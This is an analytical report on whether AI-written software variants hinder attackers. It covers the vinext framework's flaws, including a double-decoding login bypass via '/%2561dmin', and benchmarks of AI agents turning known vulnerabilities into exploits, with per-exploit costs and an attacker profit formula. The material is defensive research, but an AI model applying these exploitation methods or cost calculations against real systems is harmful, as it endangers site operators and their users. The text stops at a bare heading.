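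A truly random 16-character password would take about 2⁹⁸ guesses to find. Based on the characters Claude tended to choose, Irregular estimated that its passwords would take about 2²⁷ guesses, or 134 million. A standard computer can try that many in seconds if it has a stolen file to test them against. A 20-character password from GPT-5.2 would take only about a million guesses.

Predictable AI-written passwords become a software flaw when coding agents put them into the programs and settings they write, often without telling the developer. Irregular found an example in the settings for a database, and searches of public code for typical fragments of AI-written passwords returned dozens of results. This is the clearest case of an attack that works unchanged across differently written programs, because an attacker could try the same list of likely passwords on two applications even if they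 had nothing else in common.

The same weakness could affect any scheme that asks a model to "write this differently" for every customer. If the model tends to produce one particular alternative, many customers will get it. This is easy to fix for passwords, because the agent can call a proper random number generator. A defender could likewise choose the language, framework and design of each version at random and tell the model which to use, though the versions might still share flaws.

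### One exploit against many versions

*BaxBench*, a benchmark of web applications by Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025), comes closest to testing whether exploits carry over between versions of a program. Eleven models implemented each of 28 specifications, such as a message board or a store for credit card numbers, in 14 frameworks across six programming languages. Security experts wrote exploits for each specification, and the benchmark ran them against every version. About half of the versions that worked correctly were vulnerable to at least one exploit.

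The exploits needed no adjustment for the language or framework because most of them use only the application's public interface, the addresses and message formats that other programs use to communicate with it. The specification requires every version to have the same interface. A vendor who sends different versions to different customers would normally have to do the same, or phone apps and partner systems would stop working. An attacker could therefore send the same request with a blank reset code to every version.

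Changing the programming language does break some exploits. One of the specifications is for a calculator, and a programmer can take a shortcut by running whatever the visitor types as code. An attack written in Python then fails against a JavaScript version, but the attacker can send a Python attack and a JavaScript attack, which takes only one more request.

The benchmark's main score counts how many programs fall to at least one exploit, so it doesn't show how many programs each exploit breaks. The exploits for each specification cover 3.3 types of weakness on average, which gives a rough range. A typical type would be present in about 15 percent of programs if every vulnerable program had only one type, and in about 50 percent if every vulnerable program had all of them. In the earlier example with 10,000 machines and a $20,000 exploit, an attacker with no adaptation cost would lose $5,000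 at 15 percent overlap and make $30,000 at 50 percent, compared with $80,000 if every machine ran the same program.

Two features of the test complicate this estimate. The experts refined their exploits on sample programs written by people and by GPT-4o, so the exploits are tuned to mistakes common in such code. Some tests also inspect the application's stored data for badly protected passwords, which an outside attacker couldn't do directly.

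Newer models seem to do better. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports three runs of the same 28 specifications. When the request didn't mention security, between 25 and 35 percent of the working programs in each run were successfully attacked. In one run, supplying relevant security requirements cut that number from nine to three, though the number of working programs also dropped from 26 to 21. Each run used a single framework, so the results don't show how well an exploit for one framework works on another.

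No well-known study has taken one working exploit for an AI-written program and counted how many rewrites of that program it also breaks. The number matters for designs such as *PatchyBFT* (2026), which uses language models to vary the code of systems that run on several machines and survive as long as only a few are compromised. The paper calculates the risk to the whole system from how often rewriting introduces bugs, how often versions share them, and how likely an attacker is to exploit any given bug. It concludes that the system remains safe if the chance of exploitation stays low enough. As attackers improve, that chance rises, and the system's safety depends more on how many bugs the versions share.

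*Investigating the Innate Diversity of Generated Code*, by Forrest and Reiter, describes a project for 2026–27 on whether AI coding tools could be creating a new monoculture unnoticed. Stephanie Forrest also co-wrote the 1997 proposal to randomize whatever a programming language leaves open. The two plan to have models write programs from one specification, with and without a request for variety, and compare how the code is structured and how it behaves when run. They have not yet reported results. Their measures should show whether the programs really differ, but the Pascal and Rust programs with the same circle mistake would probably count as diverse, so finding shared security holes will also require attacking the programs.

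## What happened when AI rewrote real software

In February 2026, security researchers at several companies searched for security flaws in vinext, a large AI-written program, within days of its release. Vinext is a replacement for Next.js, a web framework that millions of developers use. A web framework handles tasks that most websites share, such as matching an address to a page, checking whether a visitor has logged in and saving pages for reuse. The hosting company Vercel makes Next.js, and its rival Cloudflare wanted a version that would run more easily on its own servers.

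### A web framework in a week

One Cloudflare engineer, Faulkner, used Anthropic's Claude to produce vinext in under a week for about $1,100. Faulkner describes the method in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*. After a couple of hours planning the design with Claude, Faulkner gave it one task at a time and had it write both the code and the tests. The code was merged if the tests passed; otherwise, Claude got the error messages and tried again. AI agents also reviewed the changes.

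Vinext had more than 1,700 small tests and 380 that ran whole pages in a browser, many of them copied from Next.js. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, it covered 94 percent of Next.js's public interface in about 67,000 lines of code, while the core of Next.js had about 194,000. Cloudflare called it experimental, although a US government beta site was already running on vinext.

Cloudflare's vinext has the same interface as Next.js but new code behind it. It closely resembles what a defender would get by ordering another version of a program, though Cloudflare didn't build it to make exploits less valuable. The two versions were not fully independent, because Claude sometimes read the Next.js source code to track down a bug.

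Vercel's chief executive, posting as @rauchg, soon announced seven confirmed vulnerabilities in vinext: two critical, two high, two medium and one low. The security company Hacktron gives a longer list in *vinext* (2026). Its AI scanner ran overnight and produced 45 findings. A researcher there removed false alarms and minor issues and validated the remaining 24 by hand. The scanner rated four of those 24 critical and seven high.

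Vercel makes the product that vinext would replace, and Hacktron sells the scanner, so both companies had something to gain. Hacktron warns that its scanner often assigns the wrong severity and that many of the 24 findings have the same cause. Vercel had found a few of the same flaws, so adding the two counts would count some flaws twice. But the main flaws were real. Hacktron published requests that reproduce several of them, and Cloudflare fixed the problems.

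### Rules that nobody had written down

One of the flaws involved saved replies. Suppose a website fetches each customer's profile from an internal service and keeps the reply for 60 seconds. Each request includes a token that identifies the customer. vinext labeled each saved reply with the web address, the type of request and the request's contents, but not the token. If Alice asked for her profile and Bob asked for his a few seconds later, Bob could get Alice's, and so could a visitor who hadn't logged in.

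Next.js prevents this with a rule that if a request contains a login token or cookie, the reply stays out of the shared store. According to Hacktron, the rule came from incidents on live websites and was not in the documentation or the tests. A person or AI model working only from those could not have known about it. vinext lacked the rule and still passed its tests.

Another flaw came from two parts of vinext reading the same address differently. Web addresses can contain codes that stand for characters, such as %61 for "a" and %25 for the percent sign. vinext decoded each address twice and ran the login check in between. An attacker could request /%2561dmin, which the first decoding turned into /%61dmin. The login check looked for /admin, so it let the request through. The second decoding then produced /admin, and vinext served the administrators' page without requiring a login.

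Next.js decodes the address once and passes the result to every stage. Each part of vinext did its own job correctly, and the hole appeared only because the parts interpreted addresses differently. Madhavapeddy's proposal to vary how programs read odd messages carries the same risk. The problem isn't limited to AI-written code. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Opennextjs/Cloudflare package* lists a very similar flaw in OpenNext, a separate tool for running Next.js sites on Cloudflare, where the login check and the store of saved pages decoded addresses differently. The affected feature in OpenNext was off by default.

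The company cubic found that vinext could silently skip a site's login check. Next.js 16 lets developers put the check in a function named "proxy", but vinext's production code looked only for the older names, so the check worked during development and stopped working once the site went live. Sanglé-Ferrière (2026), in *How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass*, blames the way Cloudflare chose its tests, which was to list vinext's features and copy tests for each one. Next.js had a test for missing functions like this, but Cloudflare did not copy it because other tests already covered the feature. Cloudflare then had to audit more than 365 directories of Next.js tests file by file. cubic sells a scanner too, and its claim to have found hundreds of bugs and security issues is harder to assess than this one documented flaw.

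An exploit for any of these flaws would have failed against Next.js, so in one sense the rewrite did what diversity is supposed to do. But a site that switched to vinext in its first week took on several serious flaws that Next.js didn't have.

### Flaws avoided and flaws inherited

In May 2026, Vercel and the developers of React, the library both frameworks use to build pages, disclosed a large group of vulnerabilities. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 12 advisories, three of them for ways to bypass a login check or similar safeguard, and reports that the latest vinext release was vulnerable to none of them.

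Cloudflare was judging its own product, but it gave specific reasons. vinext has no equivalent of some of the affected features, and it removes certain internal labels from incoming requests. Some of the protection therefore came from missing features, and a later version that added them might well add the flaws too.

One of the 12 came from React, which both Next.js and vinext use, so vinext was less separate from Next.js than it looked. GitLab's *GHSA-w94c-4vhp-22gx* (2026) describes a flaw that let anyone overload a server. The flaw was in @vitejs/plugin-rsc, a package that contained a copy of React's server code. Cloudflare tells vinext users to install this package if they want the App Router, the newer of Next.js's two systems for organizing pages. Sites with an older copy of the package were probably exposed. Cloudflare changed vinext's setup command to require a fixed version of React,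 so that nobody would accidentally install a vulnerable one.

The same package had already inherited another overload flaw from React in April, according to GitLab's *GHSA-v457-wxvj-p9w9* (2026). GitLab's *GHSA-fmh4-wr37-44fp* (2025) records a much worse flaw from December 2025, which let strangers run their own code on a server. If vinext had existed then, the two frameworks would probably have shared a critical vulnerability despite having almost no code of their own in common.

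A site can also avoid a flaw without anyone rewriting the framework. *August 2026 Security Release* (Story, Rahal and Silbermann, 2026) announced two critical flaws affecting Next.js. One affected only servers running Windows. The other was in libheif, a library for reading images, and let an attacker take over a server by having it process a malicious picture. Netlify (2026), another hosting company, told its customers that the Windows flaw didn't affect them and that their sites didn't run the vulnerable image code. Those sites used the same framework but ran it on a different system.

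For a defender, the packages each version uses matter as much as who wrote the rest of its code. If ten rewrites all use libheif to open visitors' pictures, all ten have the libheif flaw.

### A compiler and translations from C to Rust

Anthropic used 16 Claude agents to write a C compiler. It cost about $20,000, came to 100,000 lines of code and passed 99 percent of a demanding set of tests from GCC, an established compiler. Sanglé-Ferrière points out that this project and vinext both benefited from tests that people had spent years writing before the AI started. A company with a poorly tested program can't expect similar results. The failed tests still matter, because a mistake in a compiler can break a correct program.

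Rewriting C programs in Rust has a more direct security purpose. Ordinary Rust prevents overflows like the one in the login program by checking that each memory access stays within bounds. But Rust also has an "unsafe" mode that permits operations the compiler can't check, and Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* reports that older automatic translators produce only unsafe Rust. A program translated that way may still have the overflow. Galois found that relying on AI alone causes other problems, including code that doesn't compile and details the model made up.

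Developers are now combining conventional translation tools with language models. A conventional tool makes a crude translation and splits it into small pieces, a language model rewrites each piece in safer Rust, and the system compiles and tests the result before moving on. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes a simpler design, in which a model does the central part of the translation but doesn't choose the overall strategy. The design puts memory safety and correctness first and leaves elegance for later. Intel has used the tool on several open-source C projects and released it for experimental use. DARPA funds the program behind both the Galois and Intel work.

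After its trouble with image libraries, Vercel turned to memory-safe replacements that other developers had already written, so it didn't need to write its own. Web browsers use some of them. Next.js (2026) credits AI with much faster progress on connecting these replacements to the framework and confining them in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach.

### One safer version for everyone

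Vercel's change gives every user the same improved component, whereas software diversity would give each user a different one. *The Great Refactor* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes shared improvements of this kind on a huge scale. A nonprofit would use AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust before 2030, at a cost of about $100 million. It would choose widely used libraries that have few maintainers but enough tests to check a translation.

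The Great Refactor's budget comes to a dollar a line. Anthropic's compiler cost about 20 cents a line and vinext less than two cents, but those figures cover only the AI. About 70 percent of the Great Refactor's money would go to expert staff, who would check the translations and persuade people to adopt them.

IFP estimates that the project would save about $2 billion. It assumes that 70 percent of vulnerabilities involve memory, that attackers exploit one vulnerability in 200, that each exploited vulnerability costs $4.8 million, and that each fix costs $3,000. Together, these figures imply about one vulnerability for every thousand lines translated. Nearly 90 percent of the savings come from avoided attacks, so if attackers exploited only one vulnerability in 400, the savings would fall to about $1.1 billion.

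The two strategies remove different things:

| Problem | One shared version in Rust | Many versions with different logic |
|---|---|---|
| A long user name overwrites memory | Gone for everyone, if the code avoids unsafe Rust | Remains in any C version that lacks the length check |
| A blank reset code opens an account | A faithful translation keeps it for everyone | Gone from versions whose logic rejects it |
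| A flaw in a package that the program uses | Remains until someone replaces the package | Remains in every version that uses the package |
| A new mistake in the rewrite | Affects everyone, but one patch fixes it | Affects fewer sites, but may need its own patch |

A rough comparison favors the shared Rust version. Suppose Rust removes the 70 percent of flaws that involve memory and leaves the rest on every machine. A flaw from the original program then affects 30 percent of machines on average. A hundred versions with a flaw overlap of 30 percent give the same average, but the vendor must maintain a hundred programs. The hundred versions do avoid the worst case, in which one of the remaining flaws exposes every machine at once.

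Memory safety would not have helped vinext. Its code is in TypeScript, which already prevents ordinary buffer overflows, and none of Hacktron's 24 findings is a memory-corruption flaw. IFP acknowledges that attackers would move to other weaknesses. One of its examples of neglected software is Log4j, a library written in Java, which is memory-safe, yet a 2021 vulnerability in Log4j exposed systems around the world.

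The argument for perfecting one version also depends on how many flaws it has. Aitel and Geer, a co-author of the 2003 warning about monocultures, argue in *AI and Secure Code Generation* (2025) that finding and fixing flaws is worthwhile only if they are sparse. Fixing one of six flaws helps, but fixing one of 6,000 hardly matters. Removing a whole class of flaws, as Rust can, helps either way.

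The evidence from Next.js doesn't yet show which is the case. Its developers published 6 advisories in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 51 in 2026 up to November 17. They attribute the rise mainly to AI making old flaws easier to find, and 70 percent of the 2026 vulnerabilities were in code at least a year old. They expect the number to fall as they work through the backlog, but so far it has only risen.

A vendor could combine the strategies by writing every version in a memory-safe language such as Rust and varying only the logic, where Rust doesn't help.

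### How developers check a rewrite

Most AI rewrites have to pass tests that people wrote for the original. These tests catch broken features well, but they cover only what somebody thought to try. vinext's tests sent one request at a time, so they missed the flaw Hacktron considered the worst, in which two visitors who arrived at the same moment could get each other's login cookies.

Differential testing sends the same input to the old program and the new one and compares their outputs, so nobody has to work out the right answer in advance. It would have exposed vinext's saved replies if the testers had simulated two customers requesting the same address within a minute. It would also have caught the double decoding if they had thought to try an address like /%2561dmin. It can't catch a mistake that both programs make, such as accepting a blank reset code, and as in N-version programming,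 someone has to sort out the harmless differences.

Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and usually watches for crashes. This works well for the 200-character user name but badly for Alice's profile, which reaches Bob as a normal page. To catch that leak, the developer has to give the fuzzer an extra rule, for instance that no customer may receive another's data. Livshits (2026) notes in *LLMs + Security = Trouble* that language models help fuzzers reach more of a program but still not all of a large one. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, also has trouble with large programs and raises many false alarms.

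A developer can also have an AI system attack the new program, as Hacktron did. Livshits thinks a failed attack proves little, because "not found" often means "not reached". The defender's AI works within a budget and must not damage live systems, while an attacker can spend months on a single target. Newer models may also break code that earlier ones could not.

Vercel's experience supports checking code with several methods. An AI agent now tries to attack every proposed change to Next.js, and it has found security flaws in changes that had passed tests and code review. Yet when Vercel hired the security firm Trail of Bits to audit the framework by hand, the auditors found problems that everything else had missed.

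A proof covers every possible input, but it only shows that a program meets a stated rule. If the rule is that the new program must match the old one, as in Galápagos, the new program will have the old one's bugs too.

Livshits describes a tool called Astrogator that restates a user's request in precise terms, asks the user to confirm the restatement and then checks the AI's code against it. In a test on 1,260 programs, Astrogator verified correct code in 83 percent of cases and recognized incorrect code in 92 percent. A person has to resolve the doubtful cases, and Livshits expects developers who routinely accept AI code to do this badly. Even a perfect tool wouldn't have caught the flaw in vinext unless someone had first written down that a saved reply belongs to one customer.

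### How many new flaws a rewrite adds

The 2026 runs of BaxBench are the most recent measurements on small programs. Based on those results, a vendor who ordered 100 working versions of a similar program without mentioning security could expect 25 to 35 of them to have at least one vulnerability before any security review.

Older measurements vary more. Livshits cites a study in which models produced vulnerable code 9.8 to 42.1 percent of the time, depending on the model. In another, static analysis found 11.2 percent more security issues in GPT-4o's C solutions to contest problems than in human ones. When the researchers asked the model to correct its mistakes, it often introduced new vulnerabilities into code that had been safe. Those models are now old, so the exact figures are probably a poor guide to current ones.

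There is much less evidence for large programs. Hacktron reported 24 findings in vinext, about one for every 2,800 lines, and the 51 advisories for Next.js amount to about one for every 3,800 lines of its core. The similarity is misleading because Hacktron's findings, some of them trivial, came from a single overnight scan, while many researchers spent most of a year looking for flaws in Next.js. Also, many of the Next.js vulnerabilities were in third-party image libraries. A fair comparison would need the same scanner, the same effort and the same definition of a flaw.

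About 15 of the 51 Next.js vulnerabilities were in code less than a year old, written while Vercel's teams were using AI to add features faster. Vercel doesn't report how much of that code AI wrote. But new code still introduces flaws, whether people or AI write it, even in a well-funded and closely watched project.

### Looking after many versions

The $1,100 paid for a first draft of vinext. Cloudflare's *Next.js applications, powered by Vite* (2026) presented vinext 1.0 as ready for production on September 28, seven months after the week in which Faulkner built that draft. Somebody still has to keep the program secure for as long as people use it.

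Each new version makes advisories harder to apply. For the 12 advisories of May 2026, Cloudflare gave three different sets of instructions. Next.js users had to upgrade, vinext users needed a recent version of React, and OpenNext users had to update the copy of Next.js inside their own applications. A vendor with 100 versions would have 1,200 combinations of version and advisory to check. AI agents could do much of that work, but any version they wrongly marked "not affected" would stay vulnerable. A firewall can't always block attacks in the meantime. For nine of the 12 advisories, Cloudflare concluded that a general blocking rule might break its customers' websites, though customers could write their own rule for five of those nine.

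Fixes can also be incomplete. In *Next.js Security Update*, Story and Markbåge (2025) told people who had just upgraded to upgrade again because the first fix for a React flaw had not fully worked. The React team had only one program to correct. If 30 versions had the same flaw in differently written code, each would need its own fix, and any of those fixes could be incomplete.

Researchers had found that React flaw while studying the patch for a more serious one. Aitel and Geer expect AI to make this kind of discovery routine, so that every patch in effectively any program publicly reveals the flaw it fixes. Diversity helps if only one version has the flaw, because attackers can't use the patch against the others. But if 30 versions share the flaw, diversity does harm, because attackers can learn from the first patch released what to look for in the other 29.

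Users of the same program also benefit from one another's discoveries. Vercel pays outside researchers for vulnerability reports, hired Trail of Bits and releases fixes about once a month, and every Next.js site gets the results. Few researchers would bother to study a version with 100 users, and a report about it might protect only those 100.

A vendor can recover some of this by turning each report into a test for all its versions. For example, the request for /%2561dmin can test any version that has a protected /admin page. The versions still have separate code, but all of them are tested against the same growing collection of known attacks.

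Identical copies also make tampering easier to detect. Suppose someone breaks into the computer that builds the login program and adds a back door. A customer can calculate a fingerprint, a short code derived from the whole file, and compare it with other customers' fingerprints. An outsider can also compile the published source code and check whether the result matches what the vendor shipped. If every customer has a different program, a different fingerprint no longer suggests tampering.

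With machine-level diversity, the vendor can make each copy verifiable by recording the random choices behind it, so that an outsider can rebuild exactly the same file. AI-written versions are harder to verify because the same request may not produce the same program twice, so the vendor has to keep the source code of every version. An outsider can then confirm that a customer's copy came from that source, but someone still has to read each version's source to check for back doors.

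### Software that attackers cannot read

Many of these problems seem smaller if each customer's program is private. In the CSO essay, Schneier bases the case for private "instant software" on the effort needed to find flaws. Someone who finds a flaw in a widely used program can use it against many targets, so the effort is spread across all of them. A program that an AI wrote for one company offers only one target, and outsiders normally have no copy to examine.

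Schneier expects open-source software to attract the most attacks because anyone can read it. But keeping source code secret may not be enough to protect a commercial product, because he thinks AI systems will soon be able to find vulnerabilities from the shipped copy alone. Private code has the advantage mainly when no copy leaves the company, as with a program that runs only on the company's servers.

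Schneier acknowledges that much of this software will also stay in use for a long time. A billing system that runs for five years gives attackers five years to probe it. Each program also costs more to defend. Schneier notes that defenders save money by sharing what they find, and that without sharing, each has to do its own research. A company whose program nobody else uses can share general lessons but not patches.

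The vinext flaws suggest another limit, which is that attackers don't always need to read the code. Anyone can send /%2561dmin to a million websites and see which ones return an admin page. Kordonsky and colleagues likewise predicted flaws in AI-written websites from features visible to visitors. Secrecy protects much better against an attack that depends on a peculiarity deep inside one program.

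Even private programs usually contain public packages. If a company had kept its custom website's code secret but used an unpatched copy of libheif to open visitors' pictures in August 2026, an attacker could have studied the vulnerable part without seeing the rest.

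## Measurements of AI attackers

AI can now write another version of a program cheaply, from about 47 cents for one of Kordonsky and colleagues' small websites to $1,100 for the first draft of vinext. But diversity hinders attackers only while adapting an exploit remains expensive, and AI agents can adapt exploits too. Several 2026 benchmarks measure how often agents can turn a known flaw into a working exploit, and some also record the cost.

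### From a crash to a working exploit

In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 898 real vulnerabilities that developers had since fixed. 520 were in ordinary programs such as the video tool FFmpeg, 193 in the Linux kernel, and 185 in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it, but not the patch. Such an input often only crashes the program. The agent had two hours to turn that input into an exploit that ran unauthorized code on a separate target and retrieved a secret. An AI judge then checked that the exploit used the intended flaw and not an easier one nearby.

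With the usual defenses off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120, and GPT-5.4 exploited 54. The other four models each exploited 15 or fewer. Mythos Preview could exploit more with more time. In a six-hour version of the test, it kept producing new exploits well after two hours, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour.

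GPT-5.5's successful attempts took 50 minutes and cost $23 on average. An attacker also pays for failed attempts, and dividing the cost of all 898 attempts by the 120 successes gives about $259 per exploit. The same calculation gives $423 for GPT-5.4. Wang and colleagues list no costs for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.4 dates from March 5, 2026, and GPT-5.5 from April 23, so a single new model cut the cost of an exploit by almost 40 percent in seven weeks. Nobody seems to have tracked the cost of rewriting software over the same period, but it would have had to fall just as fast to keep up.

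These figures describe what the models can do without their makers' misuse filters. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's filters back on and used their standard prompt, the filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5. Criminals who rely on a commercial model would have to get around such filters, and the benchmark doesn't measure how much effort that would take.

### What randomization still stops

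Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with standard defenses switched on.

| Software | Defenses | Mythos Preview, off → on | GPT-5.5, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | ASLR and stack canaries | 107 → 25 | 71 → 10 |
| V8 | ASLR and a sandbox around JavaScript objects | 38 → 17 | 27 → 3 |
| Linux kernel | Kernel ASLR and limits on a feature that exposes more of the kernel | 12 → 3 | 22 → 8 |
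| Total | | 157 → 45 | 120 → 21 |

GPT-5.4 fell from 54 exploits to 3, and the weaker models fell to none.

The group turned on both defenses in each row together, so no figure measures the effect of randomization alone. The best indication comes from the ordinary programs, where ASLR probably accounts for most of the drop from 107 to 25, because a stack canary mainly protects return addresses and many memory flaws don't involve those. The drop somewhat overstates the defenses' effect, because the group repeated only tasks that had already succeeded, and some of those would have failed a second time even with the defenses off.

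The surviving exploits got past ASLR with methods derived from attacks that Shacham, Snow and their colleagues demonstrated. Some agents changed only part of an address and guessed the few bits that were still uncertain, and others used leaks that revealed the kernel's location. Unlike in the earlier attacks, a model determined which method to use.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 known V8 flaws with every standard V8 defense on. The models were given the patch for each flaw and allowed three runs of 300 steps per flaw. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 18 of the 41. None of the eight publicly available models did so under the same conditions, though GPT-5.5 succeeded on one flaw, for $17.80, when it ran inside OpenAI's own coding tool. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview's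 total rises to 21 with a second set of runs, in which the test software prompted the model to keep going or wrap up. Mythos Preview's 123 runs in the main test cost an average of $204 each, or about $25,000 in total, which is roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws it exploited.

The grading in *ExploitBench* also serves as a small test of randomization. The grader ran each submission three times, with a different memory layout each time, and gave credit only if it worked every time. This defeated 429 submissions that contained fixed addresses. The 18 successful exploits had to discover the layout as they ran, so they should also work on new layouts with almost no extra work.

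Against a capable agent, then, randomizing the layout mostly makes the first exploit harder to develop and adds little to the work of adapting it to other copies. Randomization is still worth having, since most of the exploits in *ExploitGym* failed against it. But it doesn't give each machine separate protection, which was the original purpose of making every copy different.

Building the software differently may hinder attackers more. Wang and colleagues observe that changing the Linux kernel's version or settings can alter its behavior so much that each build needs its own strategy. Lee and Brumley didn't test this, because each of their exploits had to work on only one build.

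### Scores since May

In May, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic expected models as strong as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model had exploited the intended flaw in 42.4 percent of *ExploitGym* tasks, compared with 17 percent for Mythos Preview in May. Part of the increase comes from removing the time limit, though OpenAI says the limit makes little difference for a model this fast. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 does much better than Claude Opus 5 on both benchmarks, and in OpenAI's comparison they scored 30.4 and 22 percent on *ExploitGym*.

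GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on *ExploitBench*. The flaws in that benchmark are public, and a model may have learned about them in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws found between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39 percent on this test. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5 percent, or 11.5 percent with looser limits. Some of the 20 flaws may not allow code execution, so a perfect score might be impossible. Still, the drop from 100 to 39 percent suggests that scores on older flaws overstate how well an agent would do against an unfamiliar one.

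The results of an outside test are consistent with OpenAI's. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses to write exploits.

### Moving an exploit to another version

None of these tests gives the agent an exploit for one variant and asks it to attack another. Nguyen-Huu, Nguyen and colleagues came closest in *CrossPloit* (2026). They took working exploits for 45 vulnerabilities in Python web software and tried them on older versions of the same programs, which public databases didn't list as affected. They confirmed that 149 of these older versions were vulnerable, but the original exploit worked unchanged on only 22. Ordinary differences between releases had broken it on the other 127, or 85 percent.

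Agents could often repair the exploit, which makes this result less encouraging for diversity. The best combination of model and tools, which used Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded on 58.3 percent of the 127 cases. The agents did worst where the original route to the flaw no longer existed, and no combination solved more than 37.9 percent of those cases.

For example, the web framework Django has a function that strips punctuation from links. Certain text makes the function extremely slow, so an attacker can use it to tie up a server. The published exploit didn't work on Django 4.0, which lacked the branch of code the exploit relied on. But another branch of the same function had the same weakness, and different text could trigger it. Someone who ran only the published exploit would have wrongly concluded that Django 4.0 was safe, and a defender who tests a new variant only with old exploits could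 make the same mistake.

Nguyen-Huu and colleagues also measured how much the original exploit helps. For one agent, removing the exploit and the instructions for setting up its environment cut the success rate from 50.4 to 15 percent. Some of that drop is probably due to the missing instructions. Still, a working exploit for one version seems to make the next version much easier to attack, an advantage attackers lose when variants don't share the flaw.

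The 58.3 percent could be too high for AI-written variants, because human experts had already adapted every exploit in the set and the agents had both the source code of the version they were attacking and the patch for the flaw. It could also be too low, because Opus 4.6 is no longer a strong attacker and produced only 15 exploits in *ExploitGym*. Two releases of Django are more alike than two independent rewrites in some respects and less tidy in others, which could shift the figure either way.

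### Putting measured prices into the profit formula

Flaws in web applications are much cheaper to exploit than flaws in browsers. CVE-GENIE, a group of cooperating AI agents, takes entries from the public catalog of known vulnerabilities (CVEs), rebuilds each vulnerable program and tries to exploit it. Shaikh (2026), in *FORGE*, reports that it succeeded on 51 percent of 841 entries at $2.77 each. The system's own paper, *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), reports about $2 and 18 minutes for a success and up to $4 and 35 minutes for a failure. The $2.77 therefore looks like an average over all attempts, in which case each success would cost about $5.40 once failures are included.

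Shaikh's own system, FORGE, succeeded on 68 percent of 603 entries at $1.50 each. Its task was easier because it attacked small applications that another agent had built to expose the flaw, and it only had to trigger the flaw to succeed.

Only 37 of CVE-GENIE's 841 entries were memory flaws in programs written purely in C or C++. Most of the others were flaws that attackers can exploit even when memory layout is randomized, like the blank reset code. So exploits are cheapest to produce for flaws that defenders would have to rewrite code to remove.

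In the earlier example, 100 variants each ran on machines worth $1,000 to an attacker, and the first exploit cost $20,000. Suppose that the attacker now sets an AI agent on each of the other 99 variants, and that the agent succeeds on only some of those that have the flaw:

profit = $1,000 + (other variants with the flaw × success rate × $1,000) − $20,000 − (99 × cost per variant)

If every variant has the flaw, there are 99 others to exploit. At 30 percent overlap there are 29.

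| Attacker | Cost per variant | Success rate | Result at 100% overlap | Result at 30% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-GENIE | $2.77 | 51% | $31,200 profit | $4,500 loss |
| An agent that never fails, at the same price | $2.77 | 100% | $79,700 profit | $9,700 profit |
| GPT-5.5 in *ExploitGym*, defenses off | $34.55 | 13% | $9,200 loss | $18,500 loss |
| Mythos Preview in *ExploitBench*, defenses on, three runs | $612 | 44% | $19,000 loss, stopping after the first variant | $19,000 loss, stopping after the first variant |

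At CVE-GENIE's price, trying all 99 variants costs $274. The adaptation cost is now almost zero, and the defender's remaining protection is that the agent often fails. An agent that fails half the time reduces the attacker's profit about as much as halving the flaw overlap would. But that protection shrinks as models improve, while a variant without the flaw stays immune to exploits for it.

The browser figures look much better for defenders. An attacker who spends $612 for a 44 percent chance at $1,000 loses money on average, but would profit if each variant's machines were worth $10,000, as they might be at a bank. The 13 percent figure for GPT-5.5 probably understates an attacker's chance of adapting an exploit, because some of the flaws in *ExploitGym* may be impossible to exploit, while an attacker adapting an exploit knows that the flaw has been exploited at least once.

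All of these are list prices for legitimate researchers, and the table ignores the risk that failed attempts alert the defender.

### When the attacker has to find the flaw

The measured prices are only a proxy because each of these tasks began with a known flaw. An attacker facing a private variant doesn't know whether the variant has the flaw, and may not have its code.

In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents no source code, only compiled copies of a program from before and after a security patch. The agents had to work out what the patch fixed. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 triggered the patched flaw in 88 of 100 tasks and exploited it in 20. Claude Opus 5 triggered 85 and exploited 6, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 triggered 64 and exploited none. When the researchers turned on standard hardening, which includes randomizing where the program's code sits in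 memory, Codex could repeat only 2 of its 20 exploits.

Wijayadi and colleagues also tested how much access to the patched copy helps an attacker. On 20 of the tasks, Codex exploited two programs when it had only the old copy and five when it had both the old and patched copies. These numbers are small, but they support Franz's argument that unique copies would help by disrupting comparisons between old and patched versions.

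Hiding source code seems to protect software less than it used to. SRE-Bench tests how well models can work out what a compiled program does. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88 percent of the tasks on the first attempt, up from 56 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A variant that lacks the expected flaw may not stop the agent either, because the agent could exploit a different one. In *ExploitGym*, Mythos Preview captured another 69 secrets, and GPT-5.5 another 90, by exploiting a flaw other than the intended one. Usually the agent came across a more useful flaw while studying the intended one. In rarer cases it decided that the intended flaw was unusable and looked elsewhere in the program.

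Counting those captures, GPT-5.5 broke into 210 of 898 targets, or 23 percent, at about $35 an attempt. If it did as well against 100 variants with nothing in common, an attacker could skip the $20,000 exploit, spend about $3,500 on agents and come out about $19,900 ahead. Real attackers would do worse, because the agents in *ExploitGym* had the source code and an input that already triggered a flaw, and the defenses were off. Wang and colleagues also warn that the models may have known of other flaws in such old software. Still, the calculation shows how low overlap could stop protecting a population once new exploits become cheap, as theory predicted.

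### The same attack, a hundred times

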